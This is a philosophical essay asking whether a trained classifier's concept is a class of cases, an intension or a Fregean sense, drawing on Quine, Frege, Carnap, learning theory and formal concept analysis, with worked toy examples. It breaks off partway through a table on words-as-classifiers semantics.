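# What concept a trained classifier has: a class of cases, an intension or a sense

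## Classifiers, extensions, intensions and senses: the basic ideas

A classifier is a system that assigns a label, or a score for a label, to each input. A spam filter labels emails "spam" or "not spam", and an image classifier labels some photographs "dog". Engineers build most classifiers by training: they gather examples that people have already labelled, and a procedure adjusts the system until its labels match the ones people gave. When the classifier works well, people often say that it has learned the concept of spam, or of a dog.

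Philosophers and logicians disagree about what a concept is, and their answers lead to different accounts of what a trained classifier has learned. Some identify a concept with the class of things that fall under it. Others identify it with a rule, or with a function that would sort every possible case. Still others identify it with a sense, a particular way of picking out the cases. Others hold that a concept depends on how its user acquired it and in what surroundings.

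### How people train a classifier

Université Côte d'Azur's *Fully connected neural networks*, a chapter of lecture notes, describes the usual set-up for training. It starts with N inputs, each written as a list of numbers that describe its features and each paired with a label. The aim is to find a function f whose predictions are as close as possible to those labels. The function contains adjustable numbers, called weights, and training means finding good values for them. The input domain is the set of all inputs the classifier could receive, whether or not they ever occur. Training examples usually make up a tiny part of this domain. For example, a black-and-white image of only 10 by 10 pixels has 2^100 possible versions, or about 10^30.

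The simplest kind of classifier multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and turns the total t into a score with the formula 1/(1 + e^−t). The score falls between 0 and 1, and the course notes *Supervised Learning for Classification* interpret it as the probability that the label applies. A total of 0 gives a score of 0.5, a total of 5 gives about 0.993, and a total of −5 gives about 0.007.

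To compare scores with labels, engineers choose a loss, a number that is low when a prediction is good and high when it is bad. The common choice for yes/no labels is cross-entropy. If the classifier gives "yes" probability p, the loss is −log p when the true label is "yes" and −log(1 − p) when it is "no". The DS100 course notes explain this choice by comparing cross-entropy with squared error, which never exceeds 1 for a single example, even when the classifier gives the correct label probability 0. Cross-entropy grows without limit as the probability given to the correct label approaches 0. With natural logarithms, the loss is about 0.01 when that probability is 0.99 and about 4.6 when it is 0.01. Training then changes the weights in many small steps, each chosen to reduce the average loss over the training examples.

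A low training loss may only mean that the classifier fits the examples it has already processed. Lecture notes from the University of Cambridge describe the standard check, which is to set part of the data aside before training and measure the average loss on it afterwards. Usually both parts come from the same source, so the check will not expose a coincidence that occurs throughout that source.

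A threshold turns a classifier's score into a label. In the spam example in Google's *Thresholds and the confusion matrix*, the model gives each email a probability, and the people who deploy it choose the threshold above which an email goes into the spam folder. With the same weights, an email that scores 0.75 counts as spam if the threshold is 0.7 and as legitimate if it is 0.8. Which inputs get the label therefore depends on both the weights and a choice that somebody makes after training.

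University of Washington's *Introduction to Machine Learning (Non-Majors)* illustrates a limit of weighted sums with functions of two yes/no inputs, written as 1 and 0. A perceptron adds its weighted inputs to a constant and outputs "yes" when the total is above zero. With weights of 1 and 1 and a constant of −1.5, it outputs "yes" only when both inputs are 1. According to the notes, this is one of many solutions (a constant of −1.2 works equally well), because there are only four data points to fit. But no single perceptron can compute "exactly one of the two inputs is 1", because no straight line separates the "yes" cases from the "no" cases.

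A small network can detect whether exactly one of two inputs is 1. One unit detects whether at least one input is 1, another detects whether both are, and a final unit outputs "yes" when the first is on and the second is off. The two detecting units form a hidden layer, so named because it lies between the input and the output. Large neural networks have many such layers. A representation is activity inside a network that carries information about the input and that the network uses to produce its output. Two networks can give the same outputs using different representations.

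### Extension

The extension of a concept is the set of things to which it applies. *Two Dogmas of Empiricism* (Quine, 1951) defines the extension of a general term as the class of all entities of which the term is true. In its now-standard example, the terms "creature with a heart" and "creature with a kidney" are "perhaps alike in extension but unlike in meaning". The example assumes that every animal with a heart also has a kidney and vice versa, so a complete list of the creatures with hearts would contain the same animals as one of the creatures with kidneys.

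Two concepts are coextensive if they apply to exactly the same things, but a claim that they are coextensive is definite only once the set of cases is stated. Guigon (2015), in *Coextension and Identity*, gives the example of Chilito, a thing that is both red and spicy. If the red things are now exactly the spicy things, but Chilito will later turn brown and stay spicy, then "red" and "spicy" are coextensive among present things but not once future things are included.

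### Intension and rule

Even if every actual creature with a heart has a kidney, there could have been a creature with a heart and no kidney. Guigon therefore classes the pair as a contingent coextension. The two concepts differ in intension, which is a function that gives a concept's extension in every possible situation. If I(w) is the set of things that have a heart in situation w, and J(w) is the set of things that have a kidney in w, then I and J give the same set for the actual situation but different sets for some others. Two concepts have the same intension only if their functions agree for every w.

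The idea goes back largely to the logician Rudolf Carnap, who worked with what he called state-descriptions. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intensional Logic* explains, a state-description settles, for each basic sentence of a language, whether that sentence or its negation holds. Two predicates have the same intension if they have the same extension in every state-description. "Human" and "featherless biped" apply to the same beings in the actual state-description, plucked chickens aside, but to different beings in others. Perry, in *Semantics, Possible-Worlds*, gives Bertrand Russell's more careful version, "featherless biped that is not a plucked chicken", which removes that exception but still differs in intension from "human".

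Later logicians replaced state-descriptions with possible worlds, which are complete ways things could have been. Perry describes how they then treated a property as a function from worlds to extensions. A situation may need to include more than a world, since what a sentence or word applies to can vary with the time, place and speaker. In *'Tensions*, David Lewis combines the world, time, place and speaker into an index, and treats the intension as the function from indices to extensions.

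Quine treats "intension" as another word for meaning in general, and the teaching slides *Intensional Semantics* use it for a rule or instruction that determines an extension. Here "intension" means only the function. A "rule" is a condition someone can state, or a procedure someone or something can carry out, to decide cases. The two need separate words because several rules can share one intension.

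The slides illustrate this with two ways to check whether all A's are B's. One is to go through the A's and see whether each is in the set of B's. The other is to count the A's, count the A's that are also B's, and compare the numbers. For finite collections, the two procedures always give the same answer, although only one involves counting. Such differences may affect behaviour. For "most A's are B's", one procedure uses the total number of A's and another uses the number of A's that are not B's. The slides therefore predict that people will prefer to match the sentence with pictures that make the number their procedure uses easy to see.

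### Sense

Unlike the terms in the heart and kidney example, "triangular" and "trilateral" share an intension as well as an extension, because every possible triangular figure has three sides and every possible trilateral figure has three angles. But "triangular" picks out figures by their angles and "trilateral" by their sides, so many philosophers conclude that the words differ in sense, which is the way something is presented or picked out.

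A distinction is hyperintensional if it separates contents that agree in every possible situation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hyperintensionality* (2021) gives the example of a job application. A 40 per cent chance of success is the same prospect as a 60 per cent chance of failure, yet people more readily believe in a good outcome when they hear the version about success. Mathematical truths are another example. Perry notes that if the content of a sentence is just the set of possible worlds in which it is true, all true mathematical sentences have the same content, and someone who knows that 7 + 5 = 12 would thereby know every other mathematical truth.

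Philosophers dispute whether "triangular" and "trilateral" differ in content. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Robert Stalnaker explains apparent ignorance of a necessary truth as ignorance of what a sentence expresses. Timothy Williamson holds that the intuitions behind hyperintensional distinctions come from unreliable rules of thumb. In one of his examples, people accept that Vera is a vixen because she is a female fox, but reject that she is a female fox because she is a vixen. "Vixen" and "female fox" are synonyms, so people are distinguishing between sentences that cannot differ in meaning. Lewis was more willing to distinguish being triangular from being trilateral, and suggested doing so by giving these properties an internal structure built from possible worlds and sets.

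Whether two predicates stand for the same property is a separate question from whether they have the same sense. Guigon argues that predicates with different meanings need not stand for different properties. He defends a view on which "triangular" and "trilateral" ascribe the same property to a figure, and on which having a heart and having a kidney are also the same property. Someone can accept this and still hold that the predicates in each pair present their shared property in different ways.

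The best-known example of a difference in sense comes from the German logician Gottlob Frege, who introduced the term in 1892. The morning star and the evening star are the same object, the planet Venus. Yet "the morning star is the morning star" is trivial, while "the morning star is the evening star" reports an astronomical discovery. Frege's explanation, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on intensional logic puts it, is that one expression presents Venus as a body last seen in the morning before the sun obscures it, and the other as a body first seen in the evening. Different people can grasp the same sense, whereas an idea, as Frege used the word, is private and varies from person to person.

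Frege's example uses expressions for a single object, whereas a label such as "dog" applies to many. For labels, Frege used "concept" to mean what the word refers to, not its sense. His example leaves open whether the two expressions differ in intension. If "the morning star" is short for a description of what people see at dawn, it picks out a planet other than Venus in some possible situations, and the intensions differ. If both expressions are only tags for Venus, as the logician Ruth Barcan Marcus argued about names, they pick out Venus in every possible situation and have the same intension. The triangle example avoids this question because nobody disputes that its two words apply to the same things in every possible case.

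### Three classifiers on eight inputs

A very small example brings these distinctions to bear on trained systems. Suppose that every input consists of three yes/no features and nothing else. There are then 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible inputs. The trainers supply labels for only the four inputs in which features 1 and 2 agree: "yes" when both are present and "no" when both are absent. Three classifiers fit those labels:

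- A answers "yes" exactly when feature 1 is present.
- B answers "yes" exactly when feature 2 is present.
- C computes "(1 and 3) or (1 and not 3)" and answers "yes" when the result is true.

In the table, 1 stands for "present" or "yes" and 0 for "absent" or "no".

| Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | In training? | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | yes | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | yes | 0 | 0 | 0 |
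| 0 | 1 | 0 | no | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | no | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | no | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | no | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | yes | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | yes | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A and B agree on all four training inputs and disagree on the other four. They can also have the same training loss. Suppose A gives feature 1 a weight of 10 and adds a constant of −5, and B does the same with feature 2. On every training input, each classifier's total is then 5 or −5, with the correct sign, and its loss is about 0.007. There are 256 ways to assign "yes" or "no" to the eight inputs, and 16 of them, including A's and B's, match the four training labels.

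A and C agree on all eight inputs but compute the label differently. A needs only one weighted feature. C can be implemented as a network whose hidden layer has one unit that turns on for "1 and 3" and another that turns on for "1 and not 3", followed by an output unit that produces "yes" when either is on. Changing feature 3 while feature 1 is present switches one hidden unit off and the other on, but the label stays the same.

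Suppose that features 1 and 2 agree in every input that actually occurs. Then A and B are like the earlier example of the heart and the kidney, because they label the same actual inputs but would differ on an input with feature 1 alone. A and C are like "triangular" and "trilateral", because they agree on every possible input.

The accounts of what a concept is give these verdicts:

| What the concept is | Do A and B have the same concept? | Do A and C? |
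|---|---|---|
| The class of labelled cases, among the four training inputs | Yes | Yes |
| The class of labelled cases, among all eight inputs | No | Yes |
| An intension | No | Yes |
| A rule, identified by its steps | No | No |
| A sense | No | No, if a different computation amounts to a different way of picking out the cases |
| Something that training history and surroundings fix | The labels alone do not settle it | The labels alone do not settle it |

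The sense view needs its condition because Frege's senses are ways in which a thinker grasps something, and a difference in wiring is not necessarily a difference in how something is grasped. A defender of senses could therefore decide that A and C share one. The entries for training history stay open because the table leaves out who trained the classifiers, for what purpose and on what kinds of things. If the same people trained all three to apply the same label to the same kind of thing, someone who holds the historical view may say that A, B and C all have one concept and that at least one of them misapplies it.

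### What the trainers want, what the network has and what an interpreter may say

The question "which concept is it?" can be about at least three things: the target concept, which the trainers want the classifier to apply; the learned concept, which the trained classifier in fact has, if it has one; or the description that an interpreter, someone who studies the classifier from outside, has good reason to give.

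The answers can differ even in the small example. Suppose the trainers' target concept is the presence of feature 2, but training produces classifier A, whose labels follow feature 1. An interpreter who has watched A handle only the four training inputs could describe it as a detector of feature 1, of feature 2 or of both together, since all three descriptions fit those inputs. "It detects feature 2" would be wrong about how A treats the remaining inputs, even though it correctly describes the trainers' aim.

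Whether A has made a mistake depends on which concept we use to judge its answer. Suppose A answers "yes" to an input that has feature 1 but not feature 2. That answer is an error relative to the target concept, but if A's learned concept is the presence of feature 1, A has applied its own concept correctly.

Each question also calls for different evidence. Trainers can explain what they meant, and their labelling instructions record it, although they may never have considered inputs that have one of features 1 and 2 without the other. Evidence about the network comes from its labels on new inputs and from its internal activity. Researchers often study that activity with a probe, a small classifier trained to detect some property from it. A probe on C's hidden layer could recover feature 3 whenever feature 1 is present, even though feature 3 makes no difference to any label C gives. Whether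 an interpreter includes that finding in a description of C's concept depends on what they take a concept to be.

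## The view that the concept is the class of cases

On the simplest account, a trained classifier's concept is the class of inputs it labels "yes". Computer scientists who work on the mathematical theory of learning define concepts this way. Philosophers writing about language and logic, not machines, gave some of the best reasons for doing so.

### Concepts in learning theory

*A Theory of the Learnable* (Valiant, 1984) proposed a mathematical model of learning from examples, in which a machine has learned a concept when it has worked out a program for recognising it without anyone having written that program. The concept is a function that takes a list of yes/no features and returns 1 or 0. In the version now in use, given in *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (Servedio, 2025), a concept is any function f from an input domain X to {0, 1},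 or equivalently the subset of X for which f returns 1. Each of the 256 ways of labelling the eight inputs in the earlier three-feature example is therefore a concept.

Two formulas that give the same answer on every input express the same concept, so the formula is not part of the concept. For example, "(1 and 2) or 3" and "(1 or 3) and (2 or 3)" agree on all eight inputs. Some of the learning algorithms that Servedio describes rely on this. The target may be an "or" of a few "and"s while the algorithm produces an "and" of many "or"s, and the algorithm still succeeds if the two functions agree closely enough. The form does affect how much computation learning takes, since finding a formula of a prescribed kind that fits the examples can be very hard. Learning theorists sometimes speak more loosely. Pitt and Valiant (1988) write that a concept is defined in terms of its component features,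 some of which may be concepts learned earlier.

Valiant's original definition, unlike most later versions, also allows inputs in which some features are undetermined. The concept applies to such an input only if the answer is "yes" however one fills the gaps. Three features then give 3^3 = 27 inputs, eight of them complete. When feature 1 is present, feature 2 is absent and feature 3 is undetermined, classifier A, which looks only at feature 1, answers "yes". Classifier C computes "(1 and 3) or (1 and not 3)". If it evaluates the formula step by step, both halves are undetermined, and so is the result. A and C agree on the eight complete inputs but not on all 27, so even someone who thinks that concepts are classes must state the domain before deciding whether two classifiers share a concept.

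### What the sample bound guarantees

Learning theory also says how many examples are enough. Suppose that the learner chooses from a finite set H of functions, called hypotheses, and that the target concept is one of them. The examples are independent random draws from some probability distribution over the inputs, each with its correct label. The error of a hypothesis is the probability that it disagrees with the target on a new draw from the same distribution. In the result that Servedio presents, a learner that outputs any hypothesis consistent with all m examples has an error of at most ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, provided that

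m ≥ (1/ε)(ln|H| + ln(1/δ)).

A hypothesis whose error exceeds ε agrees with the target on one random example with probability less than 1 − ε, and on m examples with probability less than (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). There are at most |H| such hypotheses, so the probability that any of them agrees with the target on all m examples is at most |H|e^(−εm). Setting this equal to δ and solving for m gives the bound.

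If H contains all 256 functions in the three-feature example, and we want an error of at most 0.1 with probability at least 0.95, then ln 256 is about 5.545 and ln(1/0.05) is about 2.996. Their sum divided by 0.1 is about 85.4, so 86 examples are enough. This is many more than the eight possible inputs because random draws repeat, and because the bound has to hold even for distributions under which some inputs seldom turn up.

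The bound is more useful when H is restricted. With 20 yes/no features there are about a million possible inputs, and if H contains every function on them, the formula gives a sample size of about 7.3 million. If H contains only conjunctions, such as "feature 2 present and feature 7 absent", it has 3^20 members and 250 examples are enough.

Infinite sets of hypotheses need a different argument. In *Learnability and the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension*, Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues use the concept of a man of medium build, which they define as a weight between 150 and 185 pounds and a height between 5'4" and 6'0". On a chart of weight against height, this is a rectangle. Their learner draws the smallest upright rectangle that contains all the positive examples. This rectangle always lies inside the true one, so the learner can err only by leaving out some men near the edges. Blumer and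 colleagues prove that (4/ε) ln(4/δ) examples are enough, which comes to 176 for the same ε and δ.

All these guarantees apply only to the distribution that supplied the examples. Servedio compares the learner to an animal that has learned which plants are edible in the savannah and then finds itself in a rain forest. In the three-feature example, suppose every draw comes from the four inputs on which features 1 and 2 agree. If the target is the presence of feature 2 and the learner outputs A, the error is zero, though it would be one half if all eight inputs were equally likely. A and the target are different subsets of the domain, so they are different concepts by learning theory's definition, even though the learner has fully met the theory's standard of success.

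### Frege's functions and Quine's classes

Gottlob Frege used "concept" in a technical sense close to the learning theorist's. In his 1891 lecture *Function and Concept*, he said that "a concept is a function whose value is always a truth-value". One of his examples is x² = 1, which is true when x is −1 or 1 and false when x is 0 or 2. Only −1 and 1 fall under the concept "square root of 1". Similarly, "dog" refers to a function that gives the value true for each dog and false for everything else. Frege required the function to give a value for every object, so that the concept has sharp boundaries, whereas a classifier has to label only the inputs it can accept.

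This function is what the word refers to, not the word's sense. Frege compared x² = 1 with (x + 1)² = 2(x + 1). The two conditions have the same extension, since each is true only of 1 and −1, but they express different thoughts. The first describes a square root of 1, and the second describes a number that is one less than a number whose square is equal to its double.

Frege did not identify a concept with its extension. An extension is an object, while a concept is incomplete and has a gap where an object goes. For him identity holds only between objects, so two concepts cannot be identical. In his *Comments on "Über Sinn und Bedeutung"* he described a corresponding relation between concepts, which holds whenever the same objects fall under both. His reason was that replacing one such concept with the other preserves truth. For example, if all and only creatures with hearts have kidneys,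 replacing "has a heart" with "has a kidney" in "Rex has a heart" changes the thought but not the truth-value. As far as the laws of logic are concerned, he wrote, "concepts differ only in so far as their extensions are different".

Maunu, in *Some Fregean Considerations on Predicates and Their Reference*, defends Frege's view that a predicate refers to a function rather than a set. If "horse" refers to the set of horses, then "Bucephalus is a horse" has to mean that the set of horses contains Bucephalus. But "contains" is also a predicate, so it must refer to a set of pairs, and the sentence must mean that this set contains the pair made up of the set of horses and Bucephalus. This uses "contains" again, so the regress never ends. A function avoids the regress because it already connects each object with a truth-value. The argument matters for what a predicate refers to, but much less for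 whether two classifiers have the same concept, because two yes/no functions on one domain are the same exactly when the corresponding subsets are.

W. V. Quine preferred classes because they have a clear principle of identity, which is that classes with the same members are the same class. Quine (1956), in *Quantifiers and Propositional Attitudes*, complained that nobody had an equally clear principle for attributes, propositions and what he called intensions generally. The usual proposal was that two attributes are identical if and only if the sentences that express them are logically equivalent. Quine had shown, using the logic of Whitehead and Russell's *Principia Mathematica*, that if logical equivalence is enough for identity, then applying to the same things is enough too. Coextensive attributes would then be identical even when the sentences that express them were not logically equivalent,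 which contradicts the proposal. He allowed that a defender of intensions could respond by giving up either the proposal or one of the principles in the proof.

This clarity is an advantage when comparing classifiers. An input that A labels "yes" and B labels "no" is enough to show that their classes differ, without any theory of meaning. Showing that two classes are the same can be much harder. The three-feature example takes eight comparisons, but black-and-white images of 10 by 10 pixels would take 2^100.

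### Formal concept analysis

A branch of mathematics called formal concept analysis keeps the class and adds a description of what its members share. Otsuka (2024), in *What Machine Learning Tells Us About the Mathematical Structure of Concepts*, explains that a concept in this theory is a pair. One part, the extent, is a set of objects. The other, the intent, is a set of attributes. The intent must contain exactly the attributes that all the objects in the extent share, and the extent must contain exactly the objects that have all those attributes. (Despite the similar name, an intent is not an intension.)

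The theory starts from a table of objects and attributes, such as this one:

| | Warm-blooded | Flies | Lives in water | Makes milk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bat | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Robin | yes | yes | no | no |
| Dolphin | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Trout | no | no | yes | no |

The bat and the dolphin share two attributes, being warm-blooded and making milk. No other animal in the table has both, so these two animals and two attributes form a concept. The robin and the dolphin share only warm-bloodedness. The bat is also warm-blooded, so the smallest concept that covers the robin and the dolphin has all three animals in its extent. The bat and the trout share no attributes in the table, so the only concept that covers both has all four animals in its extent and no attributes in its intent. Of the 16 possible sets of these animals, eight are extents.

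Formal concept analysis is therefore more selective than learning theory, which counts every subset as a concept. Otsuka connects this with an old complaint that theories of abstraction allow too many concepts, such as one of red juicy food that covers cherries and raw meat. The requirement that extent and intent fit each other blocks many arbitrary groupings. In the three-feature example, with the presence and the absence of each feature as attributes, 28 of the 256 subsets of the eight inputs meet this requirement. A's and B's classes are among them, but the class of inputs with exactly one of features 1 and 2 is not.

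Within a table, concepts with the same extent are the same concept. If we add a column for "bears live young", its entries match those for "makes milk", and the two attributes always appear in the same intents. If we then add a row for the platypus, which makes milk but lays eggs, the two columns differ. So the concepts depend on which rows and columns someone chooses. Otsuka notes that choosing relevant attributes takes specialist knowledge, and that extracting such knowledge from experts was a main obstacle for early AI systems. He also reports the psychological objection that a theory of this kind treats all members of an extent alike, while people classify an untypical fish such as an eel more slowly and less reliably than a typical one such as a trout.

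### Three candidates for the class

"The class of cases" could mean the training examples labeled "yes", all the actual cases, or every possible input that the classifier would label "yes".

The training examples are the least plausible candidate for the class. If the concept of a dog were the set of dog photographs used in training, a photograph taken later could not fall under it, and a lookup table that stored the training labels and returned "no" for everything else would have the concept perfectly.

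If the class consists of all actual cases, it includes inputs that nobody has collected yet. The concept a classifier has today then depends partly on what people will feed into it next year, even if its weights never change again. The weights and the threshold do determine which of all possible inputs get the label. Learning theory uses this class of possible inputs, which is the most stable of the three.

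The extension of the word "dog" contains animals, whereas an image classifier's class contains lists of numbers. Servedio suggests treating the input domain as a set of representations of objects, each giving the values of certain attributes. Two objects with the same values are then the same input, so no classifier on that domain can distinguish them. If a dog and a model of a dog produce the same pixels, no set of pixel arrays picks out all and only dogs.

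### Coextensive, empty and changing classes

The heart and kidney example is the standard difficulty for any view that relies on actual cases, and the difficulty also arises in practice with image classifiers. Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, mentions networks that distinguish wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. If the only actual cases were photographs of wolves with snow and huskies without it, the wolf photographs and the snowy photographs would be the same class. Someone who thinks the concept is that class could not say that the network picked up on the snow instead of the animal.

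Researchers run into the same difficulty when they use classes to specify the concept they are looking for inside a network. In testing with concept activation vectors, they collect images that show the concept and images that do not, and record the network's internal activity on each. A simple classifier then finds the direction in that activity that best separates the two groups. Freiesleben points out that if the concept is "basketball" and the basketballs are the only orange things in the collection, the direction could represent "orange" instead. Adding oranges and grey basketballs would distinguish these two possibilities, though others might remain.

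Concepts with no instances are a second test of this view. There is only one empty class, so if concepts are classes of actual things, "unicorn" and "griffin" are the same concept. Quine admitted that this was a problem for his own preference for classes over attributes. Someone can hunt unicorns without hunting griffins, but the class of those who find a unicorn and the class of those who find a griffin are both empty, so they cannot distinguish the two hunts. He suggested replacing attributes with sentences, so that the hunters differ in which sentence they are trying to make true. Similarly, we could tell two classifiers for empty classes apart by the words on their outputs. Quine saw that relying on sentences makes the account depend on a language, since the same string of letters could mean different things in two languages. A classifier whose output is only "category 7" also has no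 word that could identify its concept in this way.

Classes also have their members essentially, so adding or removing a member gives a different class. If the concept of a horse were the class of living horses, it would change whenever a foal was born. One could use the class of all past, present and future horses instead, but then nobody would know exactly which class it was until there were no more horses.

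### Widening the class to every possible input

Drawing the class from all possible inputs solves many of these problems. A picture of a wolf without snow is a possible input even if nobody ever takes one. So are pictures of unicorns and griffins, and a good unicorn detector will pick out different pictures from a good griffin detector. The class also does not change as animals are born and die, because its members are pixel arrays. Some different concepts still share the same empty class, such as "feature 1 is both present and absent" and "feature 2 is both present and absent".

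I think the defender of classes has not given up the view for inputs, at least if the input domain is fixed. All 2^100 black-and-white images of 10 by 10 pixels exist as mathematical objects, whether or not a camera ever produces them. The set of those that get the label is an ordinary class, and Quine's condition for identity applies to it. This set also determines an intension, because the inputs that get the label in any possible situation are the members of the set that occur there. If every input occurs in some possible situation, the intension also determines the set, and the two views describe the classifier's labels equally well.

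The reply concedes more for concepts such as dog and horse, because a merely possible horse does not exist as a mathematical object in the way that an unphotographed image does. Maunu defends Frege's criterion against the heart and kidney example by adding a place for a possible world, so that the concepts become "x has a heart in world y" and "x has a kidney in world y". These apply to different pairs of creatures and worlds, so by the criterion they are different concepts, as they should be. Maunu accepts that the predicate now refers to what Carnap called an intension. The test for sameness is still whether the extensions match, but the extensions now contain merely possible cases, and the account relies on the intensions that Quine wanted to avoid.

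The widened class also sets a very strict standard for two networks to have the same concept. A classifier labels all of the 2^100 images, most of which look like static. Two networks that agree on every photograph anyone will ever take but disagree on one image of static would therefore have different concepts. Learning theory measures how often they disagree, which is a more sensible comparison, but this requires a distribution over inputs, and the class alone does not supply one.

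### Scores, thresholds and probabilities

The class also depends on the threshold that turns a network's score into a label. Frege counted x² + y² > 9 as a relation (the two-place counterpart of a concept) because its value is always true or false. He did not count x² + y² as one, because its values are numbers. By the same standard, "scores above 0.7" is a concept and the score itself is not. One set of weights therefore gives a series of classes, each contained in the one before as the threshold rises.

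With the weights given earlier, classifier A's scores are all about 0.993 or 0.007, so any threshold between those values produces the same class. But the choice of threshold matters for inputs with intermediate scores, such as the email that scored 0.75 in the earlier spam example. If the concept is the class, raising the threshold past 0.75 gives the filter a new concept without any further training.

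The best threshold depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. Suppose that the score p is the true probability that an email is spam, that a false alarm does harm a, and that a missed spam email does harm b. Labelling the email "spam" has an expected harm of (1 − p)a, and letting it through has an expected harm of pb, so "spam" is the better label when p is greater than a/(a + b). The threshold should be 0.5 if the two mistakes are equally bad, and 0.8 if a false alarm is four times as bad. The class of emails labelled "spam" therefore depends partly on how important it is to get one's email, which has nothing to do with what spam is.

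Freiesleben argues that networks demonstrably learn to estimate conditional probabilities P(Y|X), the probability of each label Y given the input X. When all mistakes count equally, the best possible classifier chooses the most probable label for each input. Suppose that 60 per cent of the photographs with a certain blurry set of pixels show a dog and 40 per cent a wolf. The best classifier labels all of them "dog" and is wrong about 40 per cent of them. The class of photographs it labels "dog" minimises mistakes, but it includes photographs of wolves and so is not the class of dog photographs. Blumer and colleagues allow for such cases by treating some target concepts as "stochastic", meaning that each input has a probability of being a positive example.

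These probabilities determine the best label only for inputs that have some chance of occurring. As Freiesleben notes, the best predictor's values are undetermined everywhere else, and some adversarial attacks, which alter an input to make a network misclassify it, work by moving the input into those regions. This raises a difficulty for the widened class, which includes the label for every possible input, because two networks could both be perfect estimators and still have different classes.

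Freiesleben thinks networks probably learn some concepts that people use and some that people do not. But he objects to another threshold, which researchers used to match single units of image networks with human concepts. They compared the region of an image where a unit was most active with the region that a person had marked as, say, an airplane, and divided the area of overlap by the total area the two regions covered. A score of 1 means that the regions coincide. The researchers counted a unit as representing the concept if it scored above 0.04, which two regions of equal size can reach while sharing only about 8 per cent of their area. Freiesleben requires a good match and also that removing the unit damages the network's ability to use the concept, which the overlap score cannot show.

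## The view that the concept is a rule or intension

If the class of cases includes merely possible ones, the view that a concept is a class is close to the view that it is an intension. Quine argued that once we know which things a word applies to, nothing else in a speaker's behaviour could make one account of its meaning right and another wrong. Rudolf Carnap defended intensions against this argument by describing a test.

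### Carnap's test for intensions

Carnap (1955), in *Meaning and Synonymy in Natural Languages*, imagines a linguist studying the German of a man called Karl. The linguist can work out the extension of "Pferd" in some region by pointing at things and asking Karl whether the word applies. But two linguists who agree about every actual animal could still write different dictionary entries, one translating "Pferd" as "horse" and the other as "horse or unicorn". Pointing at animals can't decide between the entries, because there are no unicorns. Carnap's solution is to ask Karl about possible cases. The linguist describes something like a horse with one horn in the middle of its forehead, or shows Karl a picture of it, and asks whether he would call it a "Pferd". The answer "no" supports "horse", and "yes" supports "horse or unicorn".

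The intension of a predicate for a speaker is roughly the general condition an object must meet for the speaker to be willing to apply the predicate. Karl, Carnap's example speaker, has probably never decided whether "Mensch" (human being) covers an animal halfway between a man and a lion. Carnap therefore allows two conditions, one for "yes" and one for "no", with a zone of vagueness between them. A classifier also has such a zone if, for example, it answers "dog" above a score of 0.8, "not a dog" below 0.2, and passes everything else to a person.

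Carnap then replaces Karl with a robot that can observe objects, read descriptions and answer "yes", "no" or nothing when asked whether a predicate applies. An investigator can test the robot as the linguist tested Karl, or can study its blueprint and calculate what it would answer. The calculation doesn't require an actual unicorn. It works even for physically impossible things, such as liquid iron at 60 °F, provided that the robot receives them as descriptions, since such descriptions can still be written. Carnap considers the blueprint method more powerful because it can give a general answer, whereas testing covers one case at a time.

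Anyone who has a trained classifier's weights and knows how it combines them has something like a complete blueprint, and can calculate its label for any input. But calculating labels one input at a time is still only testing. Carnap's general answer would be a condition that holds of exactly the inputs labelled "yes", stated in terms the investigator understands, and a list of weights does not supply one. Allen, in *Carnap's Robot Redux*, uses a large language model in place of the robot. The model receives a definition of a concept and a description of an individual, and classifies the individual as falling under the concept or not. Allen accepts that the method depends on trusting the model to capture the concept's meaning.

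David Lewis named functions that determine extensions "Carnapian intensions" (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Semantics*). Quigley (2026) still defines intensions this way in *A Vector Logic for Intensional Formal Semantics*. The number of such functions grows quickly. With four individuals, two worlds and three times, a predicate has 2^4 = 16 possible extensions at each of the six combinations of world and time, and so 16^6, or about 16.8 million, possible intensions.

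### One classifier for each word

A function from worlds to extensions specifies which things are red in each world, but not how anyone recognises them. Several computational linguists have proposed that a trained classifier can supply a way of recognising them. Larsson, Ghanimifard and Dobnik (2016), in *Compositionality for Classifiers*, describe the perceptual meaning of "blue" as what allows someone to identify blue objects correctly. They model such meanings as classifiers, which they treat as representations of intensions or as parts of such representations.

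Larsson (2020), in *Discrete and Probabilistic Classifier-based Semantics*, uses the word "right" as an example, in a game where one player puts objects on a square surface and the other judges whether they are on the right. A sensor gives each object's position as two numbers. The word's entry contains two weights, 0.800 and 0.010, and a threshold of 0.090. For an object at (0.900, 0.100), the weighted sum is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.721, which is above the threshold, so the object counts as on the right.

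Larsson argues against treating the classifier as a set of input-output pairs. Some procedure would still have to produce the pairs, and the theory of meaning would leave out how people learn to classify. Because the numbers are stored in the entry, both learning and other words can change them. *Compositionality for perceptual classification*, also by Larsson, explains "far right" as the classifier for "right" with a higher threshold. If "far" raised the threshold to 0.8, the object in the example would be on the right but not on the far right.

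Schlangen, Zarrieß and Kennington (2016), in *Resolving References to Objects in Photographs using the Words-As-Classifiers Model*, train a separate classifier for each of several hundred words. If x is a list of an object's visual features, the intension of a word w is the function that turns x into a score for how appropriate the word is:

⟦w⟧ = λx. f_w(x)

The symbol λx only marks x as the input. In a scene W with k objects, the word's extension comes from applying the classifier to each object and dividing the scores by their total, so that they add up to 1:

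⟦w⟧^W = normalize(f_w(x₁), …, f_w(x_k))

To interpret a phrase, the model multiplies the words' values for each object and rescales the results so that they again add up to 1. "The" selects the object with the highest value. Suppose that a scene contains a red box, a red ball and a blue box, and the classifiers for "red" and "box" give these scores:

| Object | Score for "red" | Extension of "red" | Score for "box" | Extension of "box" | "Red box" |
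|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red box | 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.8 | 0.50 | 0.83 |
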